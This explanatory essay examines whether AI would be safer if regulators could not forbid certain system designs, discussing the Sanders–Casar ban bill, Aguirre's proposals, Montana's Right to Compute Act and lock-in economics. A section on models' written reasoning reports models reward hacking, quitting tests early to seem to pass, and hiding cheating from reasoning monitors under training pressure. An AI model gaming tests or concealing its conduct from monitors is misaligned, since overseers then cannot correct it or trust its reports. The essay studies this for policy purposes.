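# Would AI Be Safer If Regulators Could Not Restrict Which Systems May Be Built?

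## What it means to restrict part of the space of AI systems

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by punishing harmful uses of it, by controlling who may obtain it, or by forbidding people to build certain systems. Some participants in AI policy debates argue that regulators should not have the power to forbid systems. They hold that bans slow innovation and that AI would be safer if people could build any kind of system.

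There is no standard text for the view that AI would be safer if regulators could not restrict which systems may be built, so the complete argument is a reconstruction from several authors' separate work. Some argue that bans can shut out safer designs or that regulators will forbid the wrong things. Others argue that restriction puts AI into few hands, weakens outside scrutiny and defence, or drives development abroad. Opponents mainly reply that some capabilities are dangerous whoever holds them, and that some mistakes cannot be undone. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what a regulator restricts, so the terms need careful definition.

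### Models, weights and the design space

Conventional software is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a current AI model consists mostly of numbers. Developers set up a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then train it by feeding it data, scoring its output, and shifting the weights slightly to improve the score, and they repeat this a huge number of times. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives image recognition as an example. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

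The resulting skill is stored in the weights and isn't written down anywhere else. Anyone who copies the weights copies the model, at almost no cost. The trainers of a general model also don't know in advance everything it will be able to do. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its main model of 2023, to generate text accurately, but Aguirre notes that it developed many capabilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

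Training an AI model takes far more computation than copying one. By Aguirre's figures from early 2025, training models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini took about 10^25 to 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. If every person on Earth did one operation every five seconds, training one of these models would take around a billion years. Training computation appeals to regulators because they can count it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

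The design space is the set of all AI systems that people have built or could build. For most purposes, a few features are enough to describe it. Architecture is the layout of the network and of the tools and programs around it. Training method covers the data a system learns from and how its outputs are scored. Scale is largely the amount of computation used. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction, and generality is the range of tasks it can perform. A chess program and a language model that books flights are far apart in this space, even if the same company makes both. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the part of the space that the term covers changes over time.

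A region is any set of designs that share some stated features. Regulators close a region when they forbid the systems in it or require a licence to build them. They can define the region by how systems are built or by what systems can do. A developer knows before starting whether a project will exceed a given amount of training computation, but nobody can be sure whether a system will have a given ability, such as the ability to deceive people, until someone has trained and tested it.

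### Restrictions on design, release and use

A design restriction forbids or licenses systems because of what they are or can do. A release restriction governs who may obtain a system or its weights once it exists. A use restriction governs what people may do with a system, whatever its design. These correspond roughly to a state forbidding car engines above a certain size, forbidding dealers to sell fast cars to novices, and setting a speed limit.

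The plainest recent proposal for a design restriction is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy "artificial superintelligence". As reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text applies that term to any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's own short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people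 at most office work but surpasses them at little of it would therefore be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the bill's.

The bill also contains a wider, temporary ban alongside the permanent one. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same report describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their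 own functions. In Stan's account, the capacity for self-modification is only a warning sign. The bill would close off a much larger part of the space of AI systems if such capacities triggered a prohibition rather than closer attention, since many current systems can already deceive people in some circumstances.

Violators of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, but the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and they will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. They also want the US government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence,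 according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Legislators in Britain have their own proposal for a ban, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The clearest American example of a release restriction is a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and dropped that May, before companies had to comply. It placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. A company could still have built such a model and run it in the United States, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to most other countries. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A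 stricter release restriction would forbid developers to publish weights at all.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known use restrictions. Its list of prohibited practices, in force since February 2025, includes social scoring, harmful manipulation, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Because the Act restricts the use, the same emotion-recognition model can be lawful in a clinic and unlawful in an office. One or two items on the list come closer to restricting design. For example, the Act forbids systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, a practice that is hard to separate from what the system is. But the Act does not restrict the building of the most powerful general systems. Someone who wants the design space open would count this as a merit, while Aguirre counts it as one of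 the Act's two key flaws, because the Act does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and could at most keep it off the European market.

### Aguirre's proposal to close a region

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has defined a forbidden region more carefully than most. He starts with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people often define as human-level AI. He finds that definition unhelpful because people's abilities differ enormously, and a machine may far exceed people at arithmetic while trailing them at something else. (The Sanders–Casar definitions, which refer to human cognitive performance, have the same problem.) He proposes that AGI stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of all three.

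The restriction would still permit many systems, including ones that are superhuman at a narrow task and ones that are broad and clever but passive. Aguirre calls these systems "Tool AI" and expects them to provide most of what people want from AI, for instance in medicine and science. His liability rules show how the boundary would work. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness, whereas fault-based liability requires the victim to prove it.

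| System | What keeps it outside the region | Treatment of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | It is narrow | Existing vehicle regulation, no added liability |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | It is not highly intelligent | Lower, fault-based liability |
| Highly capable general model that cannot act on its own | It is not autonomous | Lower, fault-based liability |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict liability, in some cases personal and criminal |

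Aguirre wants an outright ban on superintelligence, which he defines as capability beyond that of top human experts across essentially all cognitive tasks. He would impose it through a hard cap on the computation used to train a neural network and a limit on the rate of inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. He thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips needed. Those chips can have security features that reveal their location, limit which other chips they connect to, or stop them working when a licence expires. At least the United States and China would have to decide against building superintelligence, and then bind themselves and others by agreement. In a note, he suggests other candidates for prohibition, such as self-replicating systems and systems designed to escape enclosure.

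He acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that a cap loose enough to permit useful models would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI. For AGI, he therefore relies first on liability, and later on regulation that requires guarantees of safety and controllability before development begins. He thinks the closure need not be permanent, and that more powerful systems might be built once people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

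Aguirre denies that a restriction of this kind would greatly reduce innovation. Good regulation, he writes, "just changes the direction, not amount, of innovation". Advocates of an open design space have to argue either that regulators cannot know which direction is safe, or that they will not choose it even if they know.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's legislature took the opposite approach in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights.

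The Act is broader than its name suggests. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) includes software, algorithms and machine learning in computational resources, along with hardware, and includes permits and tests in government actions, along with laws. A state licence requirement for training large models would have to meet the Act's standard, as would a county ordinance against private clusters of AI chips. The state would have to name an interest of the highest order in protecting the public and show that no less restrictive means could achieve it. A legislator who wanted to prohibit part of the space of AI systems would therefore need to explain why a rule on release or use could not achieve the same goal.

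That condition is demanding, but it still allows regulation. The definitions give four examples of interests that qualify: ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy, acting against fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and abating nuisances from data centres. These examples concern operators' risk management, people's conduct and the effects of data centres on their neighbours, and none of them rules out any part of the space of AI systems. However, the list is open-ended, and Montana could argue that preventing a biological attack is also an interest of the highest order.

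The Act has other limits. It binds only state and local government, so it could not stop Congress from passing the Sanders–Casar bill. A later Montana legislature could repeal it. The phrase "for lawful purposes" is also open to dispute. If the state made it a crime to build some type of system, its lawyers could say that building one was no longer a lawful purpose. The text does not rule out that reading, but it would leave the Act with little effect, and a court might well reject it.

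In the same year, New Hampshire legislators considered adding a right to compute to the state constitution, and members of the Ohio House introduced a right-to-compute bill.

The Act contains no claim about safety. The legislature derived the right from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025). Someone could accept both grounds and still believe that the right makes AI more dangerous.

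### The thesis and its two strengths

An openness argument is any argument that leaving the design space unrestricted lowers the total expected harm from AI. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible outcomes. For a policy *P*, with *p(o | P)* for the probability of an outcome *o* under that policy and *h(o)* for the harm in that outcome, it is

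E(H | P) = Σ p(o | P) × h(o).

Whether a restriction makes AI safer depends on its effect on total expected harm, including harm from systems it does not cover. In an invented example, a ban on one type of system prevents accidents that would have killed 10 people on average. But researchers would have used the same type of system to catch failures in other AI systems, and those failures now kill 15 people on average. The ban therefore increases expected deaths by 5. If the two numbers were reversed, the ban would be justified. Anyone arguing for openness on safety grounds has to show that the harm from bans of the first kind outweighs the benefit from bans of the second.

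Arguments from liberty or economic growth do not count towards this thesis. A right to own computers may be worth having even if it reduces safety somewhat, and a ban may be foolish because it makes everybody poorer, but neither point shows that an open design space is safer. The Montana findings fall outside the thesis for the same reason. Growth would count only if it improved safety, for example because richer companies spent more on preventing accidents, and someone would have to show that they do.

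Closing a region of the space can prevent some harms and cause others. A regulator considering it should look at marginal risk, the harm that a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that repeats what any library holds adds little. Irreversible harm, which nobody can undo or stop once they have noticed it, weighs heavily because it leaves no chance to correct the policy. Restriction itself can lead to regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency comes to favor the interests of those it regulates. It can also lead to concentration of control, in which few firms or governments decide what advanced AI does and who may use it.

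On the strong version of the thesis, regulators may not close any region of the design space. On the weak version, they may close a region only if those who want it closed show that closure would lower total expected harm. Montana's test is a legal version of the weak thesis, though it rests on different grounds. Aguirre, by contrast, invokes a precautionary principle for the most powerful systems and puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to prove safety before they build. Who bears the burden matters little when the evidence is good, but evidence about systems that nobody has built yet is usually poor, so the burden of proof alone can decide whether they may be built.

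There are two ways to defend the strong thesis. The first is to claim that closing any region of the space would do more harm than good. A single region that is clearly better closed would refute this. The second is to concede that a perfect regulator would close some regions, but argue that real regulators with this power would close so many wrong ones that everyone is safer if they never receive it. One dangerous region is not enough to refute this argument, because a critic also has to show that leaving the region open would do more harm than all the mistaken closures the power would bring. Settling this requires comparing institutions, which is much harder than comparing AI systems.

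Freedom to build a system is also different from freedom to release its weights. A government could let a laboratory train any system it likes but forbid it to publish the weights. A good argument for open-weight models is therefore not enough to justify an open design space, and an argument against publishing a model's weights does not show that nobody should have built it. Restricting release can still limit what people build, because those who download weights can train them further to produce new systems. The ban on Chinese open-weight models discussed in 2026, for example, would have restricted access to existing systems, but it would also have removed a starting point for building new ones.

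### Three hard cases

A rule's wording does not always make clear which kind of restriction it is. A licence required above a compute threshold, such as the charter in the Sanders–Casar bill, is a design restriction even if the rule does not refer to what a system can do, because the size of the training run is a feature of the system and the developer may not proceed without permission. A compute threshold alone is not a design restriction. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, 10^25 operations, to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but does not need a licence to train it. If the Commission later ordered the provider to withdraw the model from the market, the order would be a release restriction.

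A fixed threshold also restricts a different part of the space each year. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 annually. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take roughly 6 × 10^23 after three years, well below the threshold. The same threshold covers systems that few people now find alarming, such as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations by the estimate Aguirre uses. According to a summary by Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at 10^26 and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. The threshold could then change with the technology, provided that officials and legislators keep up with it.

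A limit on an input is harder to classify. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium is not a design restriction, because it does not single out systems by their features and a company could still train whatever it wanted in the data centres it already had. However, it would make the largest systems harder to build, and its effects belong in any estimate of total harm. Aguirre's cap uses the same physical bottleneck but is a design restriction, because it sets a maximum for each system.

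Aguirre's liability scheme is the hardest of the three to classify. It forbids nothing and requires no license, so a firm with enough money and confidence could build a full AGI and wait to see whether anyone sued. Yet Aguirre sets the liability high in the hope that firms will not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. Strictly speaking, the scheme puts a price on building such systems and leaves the decision with the developer, who may know more about the system than any official does. But a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to fear being held liable for one. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt activities that are clearly in the danger zone. If a judge stops a company from building a system because of what that system would be, the scheme becomes a design restriction.

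## The argument that restrictions may shut out safer designs

A law meant to make AI safer could leave developers with only the more dangerous ways of building it. This argument assumes that nobody yet knows which designs are safest, that a restriction legislators write now may happen to cover them, and that developers would find and adopt them if the law allowed it. If all three are true, people may notice the dangerous systems that a ban prevents but overlook the safer ones, because nobody will have invented them.

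There is good evidence for the claim of ignorance. Much of the uncertainty concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in this training make undesirable traits more common, and notes that the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Its authors work at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. If they are only beginning to measure these pressures, a legislature can hardly rank designs by safety. But the argument holds only if developers can rank them, and they may not be able to either.

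### Ten families of design

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the developers. Suppose there are ten families of AI design, two of them safe. A regulator may first ban four of the ten, and then a developer picks one to build. The table gives the chance that the developer builds a safe design.

| What the regulator does | Developer ignores safety | Developer recognises and prefers safe designs |
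|---|---|---|
| Closes nothing | 20% | 100% |
| Closes four families at random | 20% | about 87% |
| Closes four unsafe families | about 33% | 100% |

Closing families at random does not change a careless developer's chance of choosing a safe one, because on average it removes safe and unsafe families in the same proportion. A careful developer fails only if the regulator closes both safe families, which happens with probability 4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15, or about 13%. If the regulator closes only unsafe families, a careless developer chooses among six families, two of them safe, and a careful developer gains nothing. Closure therefore does harm only when developers select for safety and the regulator cannot tell safe designs from unsafe ones.

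Real developers and regulators fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that the developer recognises and prefers safe designs, and *k* the probability that the regulator knows which families are unsafe. Otherwise each acts at random. Closing four families then changes the chance of a safe design by

(2/15) × *k*(1 − *q*) − (2/15) × (1 − *k*)*q* = (2/15) × (*k* − *q*).

In this example, closure helps if the regulator is more likely to know what is unsafe than the developer is to choose what is safe. A developer can know of a safer design and still have a low *q*, because it may build a more dangerous one if it expects a rival to beat it to market by doing so.

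The result is this neat only because the gain and the loss both happen to be 2/15. Smaller closures are less likely to remove both safe families. If the regulator closes two families at random, this happens only once in 45 times, while closing two unsafe families raises a careless developer's chance of picking a safe one from 20% to 25%. Closing a single family can never remove both safe ones. The argument therefore applies much less to a narrow ban than to a broad one, unless there is only one safe family.

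The example also assumes that a single choice determines whether a disaster occurs. If five careless developers choose independently and all five must choose safely to avoid a disaster, the chance that they all do is 0.03% if the regulator closes no families and about 0.4% if it closes four unsafe ones. Neither policy helps much in that case, and the regulator would have to close nearly all the unsafe families to make a difference.

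### The exchange over a 2023 licensing proposal

People who worry about AI risk have argued over whether a real rule might cover the wrong designs. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced an advocacy group that wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". The group had drafted legislation for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license frontier development. The announcement set off a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write.

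One critic asked how the group would make sure that regulation improved safety. The critic wrote that regulation could greatly increase the risk of catastrophe if officials approved only safety techniques that were years out of date. A defender found it hard to imagine that officials with the power to refuse a large training run would choose to ban safety techniques instead, and could not think of a technique they might plausibly ban.

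The critics' best example was language models. One critic attributed to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, the view that language models may be among the safest ways to make agents, meaning systems that act on their own. If a rule prohibited language models and somebody built capable agents by reinforcement learning a few years later, people would face those agents without thousands of harmless systems that could have helped with computer security and watched for signs of malign intent. Researchers would also have lost a safe subject on which to practise interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The defender agreed that such a case was plausible but doubted this example, because the proposed rule would probably cover the reinforcement-learning agents too.

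Whether the draft would have covered them depends on its criteria. It counted a system as frontier AI if it passed any one of several thresholds, including the number of its parameters, the cost of training it, training on more than a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. An agent trained entirely by acting in a simulator would not have met the last two, because it would have used no text in training and could not have taken the test. Only its size or cost would have brought it under the rule, so a small, cheap one might have escaped. The critic's example was therefore better than the defender acknowledged, at least against the first draft. The group dropped the data criterion after other commenters pointed out that it would cover nearly every recent open language model.

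The group also argued that its definition covered models the authority could refuse, but would not necessarily refuse. It promised a fast-track exemption for systems that were clearly not dangerous. A critic replied that requiring approval above some scale bans everything at that scale, including safety techniques, until officials make an exception. Both descriptions are accurate. The effect on safer designs depends on how often the authority approves models, how long it takes, and whether unfamiliar designs wait longer than familiar ones.

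A more moderate objection in the same exchange concerned novel designs. Its author saw little harm in a stop button that officials rarely used, but feared that frequent use would have effects like those of California's environmental review law on infrastructure. A major project can bear only so much risk, so a developer that faces more legal risk can take less technical risk. A company with a great deal of money at stake then builds whatever officials approved last time, even though nobody forbids an unusual design that might be safer. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a later version of the proposal, would have based permits on independent private audits. Auditors may be quicker than a government office, but they too need a standard, and people write standards for familiar designs first.

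The choice between language models and reinforcement-learning agents has become less clear since 2023, because developers now make agents by training language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A ban on language models in 2023 might have prevented these hybrids, or it might have led developers to build agents that do not reason in any human language, but nobody can test which.

### Penalising a model's written reasoning

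Regulators could also forbid a single training practice, and researchers have measured the harm from one such practice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), this text, known as the chain of thought, has been a boon for safety researchers because they can read it as well as the answer. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that quit tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

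A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. When Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often changed its answer to match the hint, but on average it mentioned the hint in only a quarter of those cases.

If a developer penalises a model for writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In October 2026 Google published figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

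Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that its developers did not want. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

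If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. On that basis, hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone relying on the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scorer, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The OpenAI study found something similar, although there the penalty also reduced the cheating, as well as hiding what remained.

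A law against penalising models' written reasoning would be a design restriction, but it would seem to burden developers little. They could still penalise bad answers and bad actions, and Google already avoids penalising the reasoning. The law would also protect evidence that outsiders may need, since a company that hid its models' cheating from itself would also hide it from inspectors. If any design restriction is likely to reduce expected harm, this one is a good candidate, which counts against the claim that every such restriction does more harm than good.

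Even so, the rule would be hard to write. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which researchers trained open models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their state before reinforcement learning. The penalty did not specifically target reasoning, but the model learned to hack while writing as though it were really solving the problem. A ban on directly scoring the reasoning would not cover this case, and a ban broad enough to cover every penalty that might distort the reasoning would include ordinary training tools, some of which may make models safer in other ways.

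A flat ban on training a model's reasoning would also forbid the kind of experiments that justify the ban. OpenAI learned the effects of penalising a model's reasoning by trying it, and someone may yet find a way to train reasoning that makes it more honest. An exemption for small research runs would solve most of this problem, but legislators would have to think of including it, and researchers would need some assurance that prosecutors would interpret it as they did.

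Developers found the problem before regulators did, and at least one large company acted on it without a law. In terms of the ten-family example, *q* was higher than *k*. A law could still help by binding companies that know about the problem and penalise reasoning anyway, or that never check whether they are penalising it. The Google run was an accident, so a duty to check might achieve more than a prohibition.

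### How early adoption can lock in a design

Developers who are free to choose a safer design may still not choose it. The economist Brian Arthur described one reason in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines people arriving one at a time and choosing between technologies A and B. Those who naturally prefer A and those who prefer B are equally common and arrive in random order, but each adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to everyone who comes later.

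At first people choose according to their own taste, and A's lead over B rises and falls as if by coin tosses. Suppose a natural preference is worth 5 units and each earlier adoption is worth 1. If A gets more than 5 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. From then on everybody does, and A's lead can only grow. The lead is a random walk with an absorbing barrier on either side, and it eventually hits one of them. Which one depends on small events in the order in which people arrive. Arthur compares this to an island where drivers settle on one side of the road because of chance events in early traffic, whether or not it is the better side.

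Lock-in doesn't require chance. Suppose everyone is alike, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adoption, and B is worth 8 at first and gains 2. The first person picks A. The next compares 11 with 8 and also picks A, as does everyone after. After ten people have chosen, A is worth 20 and B is still worth 8, although ten adoptions of B would have made it worth 28. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have led the first person to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 12.

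Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Cowan describes light water as a technology that people consider inferior to others but that dominates the market, largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy wanted compact reactors for its submarines and chose light water, so the design had a long lead by the time utilities wanted reactors.

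The people who developed the navy's reactors also adapted them for power stations. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how naval reactor chief Hyman Rickover's team adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier to build the first civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The plant was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the work, became director of the government's reactor development division in 1964 and extended the navy's approach.

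The British and French governments spent 15 years trying, without success, to base the world's nuclear power on a rival design that used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. According to a history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, the last such plant was sold in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. Only Canada's heavy-water design remained as a possible competitor to light-water reactors.

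Light water nuclear reactors gained their lead through a military customer and a government development programme, not through a ban on gas-graphite or other reactors. Commercial know-how then built up around the design. This history does not fit well with the claim, sometimes made by opponents of AI restrictions, that nuclear power is a case of regulation shutting out safer technology. Regulation may, however, have helped light water keep its lead. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) lists regulatory, commercial and institutional reasons why a major technology persists, and holds that light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* blames American nuclear politics, industry interests and accumulated know-how, and argues that engineers did not develop a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

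It is uncertain how much safety the world lost, because few of the alternatives ever ran at scale and some were worse, such as the Soviet graphite reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. The history gives reason to fear a government that backs one design early, whether by buying it or by writing rules around it. But it also shows that the freedom to build something else, even with 15 years of state support, may not be enough to displace the leading design.

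### Diversity in AI research

Something similar may have happened in AI without any ban. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for evidence of this in the 1.84 million papers posted to a large preprint repository by August 2020. They took the about 89,000 papers in four core AI categories and used the characteristic vocabulary of those papers to find AI papers elsewhere in the repository. They then used a statistical model to sort the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 topics as too general or too hard to interpret.

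"A Narrowing of AI Research?" measures the diversity of research topics in three ways. One measure falls as research concentrates on a few topics, one depends on how different the topics are from each other, and one combines the two. On the first and the combined measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The measure based only on differences rose and levelled off earlier, with some variation depending on the calculation. Other ways of selecting papers and finding topics mostly gave the same pattern, though some versions showed a decline at the end. Overall, research stopped becoming more varied while the number of papers grew very fast, which is a weaker finding than that research became narrower.

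Klinger and colleagues have more direct evidence on companies. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers each, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and on its hardware and applications, such as advertising and recommendations. They did less work on other AI methods, health, and the ethical and legal implications of AI. When the researchers compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how many papers each had published, companies still tended to be narrower, but many of those estimates were statistically weak. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so profit cannot be the whole explanation.

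Deep learning's dominance may be partly due to luck with hardware. Researchers had many of its key ideas decades before they had computers that could make them work. That changed with graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games. Once deep learning worked, it attracted money, which paid for more data, chips and software suited to it. This is Arthur's mechanism, with tools and skills in place of his adoption payoffs.

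The study is limited as evidence about safety because it measures the range of research topics, and a field can write about many topics while building one kind of system. The data end before the boom in chatbots and include only what companies chose to publish. Klinger and colleagues also did not test whether the neglected methods were safer, although they list known weaknesses of deep learning, including unreliable behaviour in situations unlike its training data. Their findings do undermine the assumption that researchers will keep pursuing many alternatives if no design is forbidden. Nobody had banned work on symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic, but their share of AI research still declined.

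### Restriction as a way to redirect research

If freedom does not lead developers to the safest designs, a restriction might push them there. Aguirre's claim that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than its amount depends on this. Economic models give some support to the idea that free researchers choose the wrong direction. In a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, as Klinger and colleagues summarise it, researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology rather than keep an alternative alive, even when society would be better off with both. In another model, by Bryan and Lemus, firms race towards whatever pays soonest and neglect research with larger long-term benefits. Safety is easy to neglect in this way because most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.

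Arthur doubted that small inducements could undo a lock-in, but a ban is stronger. In the example where ten people have adopted A, now worth 20, while B is worth 8, the market could not undo the lock-in, but a regulator could by forbidding new adoptions of A. The next person would have to take B and would lose 12. The loss would shrink by 1 with each later adopter, so the thirteenth after the ban would break even and everyone after that would gain.

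But the regulator has to know that B gains 2 with each adoption. If it gains only 1, B never catches up and everyone after the ban is permanently worse off by 12. Nobody can easily measure how fast a neglected technology would improve, because neglect leaves little data. Advocates of an open design space can fairly reply that a government with such knowledge could pay people to develop B without forbidding anything. Funding neglected designs is less likely to shut out a good one, but it does nothing to stop a dangerous one. Klinger and colleagues favour policies to preserve diversity but warn that a government would face problems of information, incentives and scale in carrying them out.

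One real candidate for B is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to develop. It would explain and predict the world and state how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research, or judge whether an action that another system proposes is too dangerous. Bengio (2025) announced LawZero, a non-profit meant to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. He needed no ban to start work on Scientist AI, but he has far less money than companies spend on agents. A restriction on highly autonomous systems might direct some of that money to his work.

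Other restrictions could stop developers from building a Scientist AI. One good enough to check the strongest agents might well need enough computation to fall under the Sanders–Casar bill's pause. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill's permanent ban would also cover a system that had no goals but answered every question better than people could. Aguirre's liability scheme is more lenient on models that cannot act on their own, but his cap on computation would still apply to them.

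A rule based on autonomy would fit Bengio's design better, but it would be harder to enforce. Somebody could write a short program that queries a Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, and repeats the process. The model would be the one the regulator had approved, but the whole system would be an agent. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the programs built around a model as well as the model itself.

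## The argument that regulators will forbid the wrong systems

In the example of the ten design families, the regulator either knew which families were unsafe or closed some at random. A real regulator might also know which systems are dangerous and forbid others anyway, because that pleases a powerful industry or is easier to defend before a legislature. People who expect regulators to forbid the wrong systems often complain both that officials know too little and that they have bad incentives. These problems call for different remedies, because test results help an official who lacks knowledge but not one who would lose their budget by acting on them.

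The formula from that example can include incentives. Let *w* be the probability that a regulator who knows which families are unsafe closes those families, and suppose that otherwise it closes four at random. Closure then changes the chance of a safe design by

(2/15) × (*kw* − *q*).

If developers recognise and prefer safe designs with probability 0.6, and the regulator acts on its knowledge only half the time, closure does harm even when the regulator knows everything. More research into which designs are unsafe would not change that. The formula also favours the regulator, since an official who wants to protect an established design might close its safer rivals on purpose, which is worse than choosing at random.

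### A threshold that aged within months

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required safety plans and reasonable care from developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1 performs better when it uses more computation while answering, and that a threshold for training computation does not count this use. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

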